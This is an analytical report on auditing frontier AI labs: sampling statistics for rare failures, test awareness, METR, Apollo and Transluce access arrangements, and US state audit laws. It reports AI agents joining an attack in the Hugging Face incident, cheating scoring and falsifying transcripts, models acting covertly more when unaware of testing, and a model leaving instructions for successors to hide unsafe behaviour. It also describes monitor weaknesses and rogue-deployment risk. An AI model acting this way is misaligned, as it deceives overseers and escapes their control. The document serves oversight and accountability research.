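Some behaviour would be serious even if it occurred in only one session in 100,000. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 300,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one case. This assumes that reviewers recognise every case in the sample. If they recognise only 60%, the auditor would need about 500,000 transcripts.

Nobody can read 300,000 transcripts, so an automated reviewer has to screen them first. Suppose it recognises every true case but also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless transcripts. It would flag the three true cases and about 3,000 harmless ones. At 15 minutes each, a person would need about 750 hours to check them. Auditors of ordinary organisations can usually leave false alarms out of their calculations, but here checking them could take up most of the budget.

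A second reviewer with its own 1% false-alarm rate would leave about ten false alarms per true case if the two reviewers erred independently, which two copies of the same model probably would not. The auditor could also have the reviewer flag only the most blatant cases, but it would then miss more of the subtle ones.

OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in about five months and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to AINews. Many came from OpenAI's own staff testing it. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts, so the monitor's rate at that severity must be far lower. It raised no alerts at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as scheming. If the monitor would have recognised every such case among ten million transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million on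 how often they occur. If it would have recognised only 10% of them, the limit is 3 in a million. The true recognition rate is unknown. Outside testers found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise, according to METR's list of publications.

### Copies of one model are not independent

If 20 managers each forge a certificate, they have made 20 separate decisions, even if they were all under the same pressure. But a thousand copies of one AI model are the same program running a thousand times, much like the software in Volkswagen's cars. If a flaw makes one copy cheat when its task is impossible, the others are likely to cheat in the same circumstances.

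A small random sample of agent transcripts can reveal a common flaw. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board during the Hugging Face incident and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same tests. If there were 20,000, a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,200. If there were 50,000, a sample of about 125 would have had the same chance. The difficulty would have been reading the transcripts, which were often millions of words long.

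Because copies of a model behave alike, a clean result is weaker evidence, especially when auditors write their own tests. Suppose a model is used equally often for 1,000 kinds of task and misbehaves in only one of them, in 1% of those sessions. That is one session in 100,000 overall. An auditor who draws 300,000 transcripts at random has a 95% chance of finding a case. An auditor who instead tests 100 kinds of task 3,000 times each gets the same number of transcripts but has only a 10% chance, because the faulty kind is probably not among the 100. If it is, 300 sessions of that kind are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

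An auditor who writes tests should cover many kinds of task rather than repeat a few many times. Even if a random sample of past transcripts shows no problems, it is weak evidence about a new kind of task, because every copy of the model might fail at it together.

The number of failures also depends on what the auditor counts as a project. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents took part in the attack, so an auditor would count about 700 failures if each transcript were a project, but only one if each testing exercise were. The agents had also been exchanging messages, so their decisions were not independent. Finding the same behaviour in another testing exercise would be much better evidence of a company-wide failure than finding it in 50 more transcripts from this one.

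### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so the test is less likely to reveal a fault. Researchers can look for signs of this recognition in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate of recognition at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful results.

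A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of its model Mythos Preview, whose reasoning mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time. Probes of the model's internal activity showed unstated awareness 6.5% of the time. In another Anthropic analysis, a different technique for interpreting internal activity found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never stated it. These figures come from different models and methods, so they do not show how fast the problem is growing, but they suggest that reading the chain of thought can miss most test awareness.

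An experiment on OpenAI's o3 model examined whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If ordinary use resembled the sessions without this reasoning, an auditor would need nearly twice as many tests as samples of ordinary use to have the same chance of seeing a covert act. If a model recognised every test and always behaved well in them, no number of tests would reveal its covert acts.

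Knowing about a test doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew their work would be scored, and METR found that many of them were looking for ways to cheat the scoring. They also expected an automated checker to read their transcripts, which led some of them to try to tamper with the transcripts.

As with Volkswagen's cars, one remedy is to check ordinary use, in this case by sampling transcripts of real work. A model has less reason to suspect a test there, although it may still do so. Another remedy is to suppress the parts of a model's internal activity that are linked to recognising tests. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Outside auditors can use this method only if the developer gives them deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

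Researchers disagree about how much the tests can still show. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue long-term goals.

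### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down.

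METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and eight open-ended challenges to assess what the agents could do. For evidence of misbehaviour, METR collected incidents from published reports, the companies' private accounts and its own tests, where agents sometimes cheated. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to tests of how inclined models are to misbehave.

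The incidents cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because METR did not draw them at random from a complete list, and a company that monitors its agents closely will have more incidents to report than one that does not. The choice of models was also based on risk. Examining the most capable models first is sensible, but a less capable one with wider permissions might be more dangerous.

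The terms of the assessment limited what readers could learn from it. A company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had started and withdrawn. Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly because it depends on their cooperation, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether a problem is common to all four or comes from one company's practices.

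METR thinks periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than assessing one model at release, and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If companies know the dates in advance, an auditor would also want some transcripts from before the announced period.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026, investigating the Hugging Face incident. They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover and agreed seven questions with METR in advance. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

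The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the research model behind most of the activity or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data.

On the first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, which it found by searching for sessions that had used the message board. This risk-based selection is useful for reconstructing an incident, but it cannot show how common similar behaviour was in other sessions.

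To check whether the set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the session that had written each one. It concluded that agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did there. Even if every message had matched, a sample of 100 could only have ruled out a missing share above about 3%. Because the check started from messages, it could not find agents that had read the board but never posted.

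METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were obvious experiments. It saw no sign of larger alterations but could not rule them out.

The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts. Even if each had been only 750,000 words long, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis, which used about $400,000 worth of computing. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators also could not check in full. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

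GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of independent reviewer, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were the same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Having people recheck a random sample of the transcripts would give some idea of how much it missed.

Mother Jones criticised the inquiry as incomplete, citing its reliance on AI analysis and investigator Ryan Greenblatt's comment that the AI's output was often wrong or overconfident. METR acknowledges most of the same limits but says that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time. It also says that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

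The agreed questions did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. An auditor would have to answer both to show that a failure is systemic. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

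## What access outside assessors have had at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside assessors far more access than the six days OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to bring in such evaluators and give them access like an employee's.

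In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

Employee-like access could remove most of the limits that weaken an audit. An assessor who had it could browse internal systems, come across a project nobody mentioned, and ask staff about it, instead of depending on a list drawn up by the company. But "employee-like access" is a vague phrase, because employees of large companies often see only what their jobs require.

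### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is developing three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
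- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

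CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits to METR, whereas UA.News reports that Anthropic may remove them from METR's reports. If METR cannot see customers' sessions, it cannot sample them, and it would miss a failure that appears only there unless Anthropic's own records mention it. If METR can see the sessions but not publish them, it can still recognise the failure and warn readers that its report leaves something out.

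Model architecture may matter for safety as well as being a commercial secret. Assessors often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, and a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An assessor would want to know that before relying on the chain of thought.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports before the October announcement. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports that argument.

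The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might secretly work against the people it is supposed to serve. The public evidence METR listed for Anthropic's claims included capability tests, a pilot alignment audit, trials on models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, and the observed behaviour of released models. Nearly all of it came from Anthropic. METR had its own measurements of how long a task several Claude models could complete, but had made them for other purposes. It could therefore check Anthropic's reasoning much better than the facts. METR acknowledged that its methods would fail if a developer tried to game the review.

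The second review, by METR (2026), appeared in March 2026 and covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. This access protects readers from misleading redactions, but METR still depended on Anthropic for what went into the report.

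The third review, in May 2026, was more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February report that put the risk from automated research at very low, a conclusion METR did not think the report adequately supported. The report relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The sample size alone could be a serious problem. If 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to 14% of the staff could still disagree, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

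METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. An outside reader could have noticed this flaw without special access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In November METR published its own assessment rather than a review of Anthropic's argument. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company, and METR describes its access as high. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

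METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it. This takes substantial trust, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant, and other experts who might have interpreted it differently could not see it.

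In the three reviews, METR had limited ways to check what the company supplied, while in the November assessment it saw much more but could show readers less of it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
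- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

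Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team of six works at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will receive code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, and will be able to question checkpoints. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, poses a security risk or needs protection as intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it makes the company look bad.

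Within the selected run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and the records of OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors. The main limit is that its access covers only that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR proposed in October that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

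Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its assessors' access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

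Goodfire's role is closest to a consultant's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also describes the role as similar to contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is not much of an audit.

The table compares three of the arrangements and shows which step of detection each kind of limit affects.

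| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Step affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests | Whether the failing project is on the list |
| Selection | METR chooses among the systems it can reach | Apollo chooses within the agreed scope | Transluce chooses among material OpenAI has approved | Whether the assessor selects it |
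| Records | Internal tools, but not customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Code, training data and checkpoints, unless OpenAI has grounds to withhold them | Transcripts, raw chains of thought and safety documents | Whether the assessor recognises the failure |
| People | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Whether the assessor hears of unlisted projects and recognises failures |
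| Time | Six people; METR published an assessment three weeks after the announcement | Six people for four months | Six weeks | How many projects the assessor examines, and how thoroughly |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal models | Whether outsiders learn of the failure and can judge its cause |

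Transluce's publication terms would keep some of the most important findings from the public. For example, it could not publish a finding that an internal-only model behaved like the one in the Hugging Face incident. It would still give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would know.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's tip is therefore mainly a lead. Suppose an engineer says that staff ignored a failed safety test. If Apollo finds the test in the records, it can report the test. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Readers would be right to treat a refusal as some evidence of a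 problem, as they would a lost file.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving assessors the access it had promised. He wrote on social media that OpenAI interpreted the assessment as covering only the reinforcement learning part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

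Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were under way.

These accounts are partly compatible. Chen confirmed that the run was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run by computing power, and Meinke complained that access to one run was too little. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's limit on Apollo's access is firm or negotiable.

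Infobae reports that Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that Apollo's access was insufficient for what it has to check, and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would resemble a financial auditor disclaiming an opinion, and would be more useful than a clean report that made the limits hard to find.

Apollo's four claims show why the scope matters, since each needs evidence from a different list:

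| Claim that Apollo will assess | What it would have to sample |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage models to subvert their controls | Training runs, with their data and rewards |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Test results, including Apollo's own |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Transcripts of internal use |
| Monitors or people could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Chains of thought from many kinds of session |

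Apollo could check the first claim for one run if it had full access to that run. A sample of training transcripts, however large, cannot be used to check the third claim, which covers all internal use, because the transcripts record a model learning to solve exercises rather than staff using a finished model for real work. OpenAI's published plan for the first stage does include monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and a choice of released and unreleased models, so the written terms look broader than the scope Meinke described.

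### What one clean training run shows about the others

If an assessor checks 300,000 transcripts drawn at random from a single training run, would recognise any fault, and finds none, the rule of three limits the fault to about one transcript in 100,000 in that run. This limit does not apply to other runs.

Suppose the developer has 40 training runs and the assessor checks one at random. Even if the assessor always recognises a failing run, one clean result rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. If the assessor recognises only 60% of failing runs, a clean result can't rule out any failure rate at that confidence, because the assessor would pass the run 40% of the time even if all 40 were failing.

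An assessment of one run can still reveal problems in other runs if they share a cause. If OpenAI uses the same reward system everywhere and that system encourages deception, examining one run could reveal a company-wide failure. If one team used a faulty tool in only a few runs, the assessor would have to examine one of those to find the fault.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a failure that affects all 40 runs, a 10% chance to one that affects only five, and an 80% chance to neither. An assessor who has a 60% chance of recognising either failure in an affected run examines one run at random and finds nothing. The probability of the widespread failure falls from 10% to 4.3%, but that of the narrower one stays at about 9.9%. The overall estimate falls from 20% to about 14%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the narrower failure, which the assessor had little chance of seeing.

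OpenAI chose its largest run rather than a random one. This is a sensible risk-based choice, since the largest run may produce the most capable model and use the newest methods. But it may also get the most careful supervision, in which case smaller experimental runs could be worse.

Runs can also affect each other. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor looking at a later run would want to know whether material from an earlier one had reached it. With a list of the data, reward systems and tools that each run shares with others, assessors could say which other runs a finding probably applies to, and pick a second run that has as little as possible in common with the first.

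### Whether six people are enough

After Anthropic's announcement, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's position to that of bank examiners, but in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the company's documents, and calls the result "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

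A small team can detect a common failure if it samples at random from a complete list of projects. Six people working for four months have about 500 working days between them. They could spend half of that time reading documentation and designing tests, and the rest examining 125 projects for two days each. If 5% of projects are failing and the team recognises 60% of the failures it examines, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only one project in 1,000 is failing, the chance falls to 7%. Krell's objection is therefore much stronger for rare failures than for common ones.

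The calculation overestimates how much the assessors could examine, because a large training run also counts as a project and nobody can examine one in two days. A bigger team would reduce sampling error, but even sixty people could not sample a part of the company that the agreed scope excludes.

A targeted, in-depth review works better when assessors already suspect a problem. Six specialists could spend four months on one training run and learn a great deal about how its rewards shaped the model. They would probably find faults that a quick check would miss, but they could say little about the runs they hadn't examined.

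Staff can make a small team of assessors much more effective by telling them where to look. Suppose ten employees know about a hidden failure and each has a 10% chance of telling an assessor in confidence. The chance of at least one tip is 65%. If the company must be told about each conversation beforehand, and this cuts each employee's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one tip falls to about 10%. Adding a few more assessors would not make up for the lost tips.

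Under the terms of its access, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach them and whom OpenAI has not approved, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, but that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to them and none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Slack messages might contain safety decisions that nobody logged elsewhere.

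METR's terms at Anthropic are better in this respect, because the company encourages staff to talk. It would help further if they could talk privately. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA.

### The critics and the companies' reasons

Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He thinks embedded auditing can work only if auditors have employee-level access, instead of being hired for a specific job.

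Korbak's view deserves weight because he knew how OpenAI dealt with outside investigators, but he may judge the company harshly because he had just lost his job there. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may hesitate to help assessors after seeing a former contact lose his job.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but he thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord that AI companies signed in September and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

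OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not yet approved, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why an assessor should have to tell the company before talking to an employee.

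Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It says it uses evaluators so that people outside the company can examine the evidence it can't publish. These reasons justify withholding evidence from the public much better than withholding it from assessors. An assessor who has seen all the evidence but published only half of it can still say whether the rest changes the conclusion.

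Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings.

### Who pays the assessors

According to its *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies equipment and workspace. Declining payment removes the most obvious incentive to please the client. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

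According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward.

Past cooperation can also make an assessor less independent, even if the assessor isn't paid. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and is now judging whether OpenAI's training encourages similar behaviour. Apollo knows the subject better than most newcomers would, but it may be slower to see flaws in methods it has already examined.

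The companies still choose their assessors, as most of the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The individual Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

An unpaid assessor may still want the company to invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second assessment.

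## What laws and proposed standards ask of AI audits

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided who would assess them and on what terms, but a law can take away some of those decisions. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York have laws covering the same companies but do not require audits.

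### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. From 1 January 2028, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also hire a third party every year to check that they comply with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The bill passed both the Senate and the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

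The company chooses and pays the auditor. The payment cannot depend on the audit's result, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must use people with expertise in frontier model safety.

Much of the audit concerns the company's own safety framework, a published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, incident response and the risks of using models internally. The company must follow its framework, and the auditor checks whether it did, so a company with a vague framework may pass easily.

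The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. For security, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits could lower the recognition rate. The Hugging Face investigators had to compare about 1,300 transcripts, which would be very hard without taking notes.

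The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The company must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy. The Act also gives the auditor no explicit right to tell readers whether the redacted parts would change the conclusions, which METR was able to do at Anthropic.

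Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditor has a 60% chance of recognising a breach, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $600,000, or about 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, and a bad report that customers and investors can read probably worries companies more.

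### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any company to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, describes the framework as voluntary.

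The law gives companies some reason to use these auditors. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, evidence that an audit met a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not decide the case. A company could get this benefit from a lenient auditor as easily as from a strict one, so the agency's willingness to withdraw designations matters a great deal. The agency can consider withdrawing a designation for conflicts of interest, poor documentation or misleading audit reports. Designated organisations must also report their methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

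Under the second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the agency. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so an assessor who studies whether a model is scheming may fall outside the law.

Registered auditors may not assess their own work. This could affect assessors like Apollo Research, which helped OpenAI test training methods before it began assessing OpenAI's training, although helping to test a method may not count as designing it. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and people who worked there on the matters under audit must wait 12 months before auditing them. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law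 does not, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to list anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. This is close to what a financial auditor must disclose in a qualified opinion. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, which does not have to publish it.

### New York, Washington and the European Union

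New York dropped an audit requirement from its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's duties. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the duties set out in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) do not include an audit. Latham & Watkins confirm that the Illinois audit requirement has no equivalent in New York or California.

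New York relies more on public bodies. Large developers must register with the state and file regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help a state office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies do not choose this evaluator, so it has less reason to please them than an auditor they hired would. But if it sees only what companies submit, it will depend on them for its list of models and incidents. The state attorney general has set up an AI enforcement unit and encourages employees of AI companies to report problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

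The table compares the state laws.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | No auditor, but state bodies review frameworks |
| What it covers | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries |
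| Guaranteed access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None, but the auditor must report gaps | What developers must publish or file |
| Rules on sampling | None | None | No audit |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the auditors | Frameworks and transparency reports |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria by 1 January 2028, compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 |

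The European Union's AI Act lets the regulator choose who evaluates a general-purpose model. The European Commission's AI Office may do it itself, or the Commission may appoint independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. These evaluations are discretionary, so a developer may never have one. A voluntary code of practice under the Act also asks developers of the highest-risk models to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one.

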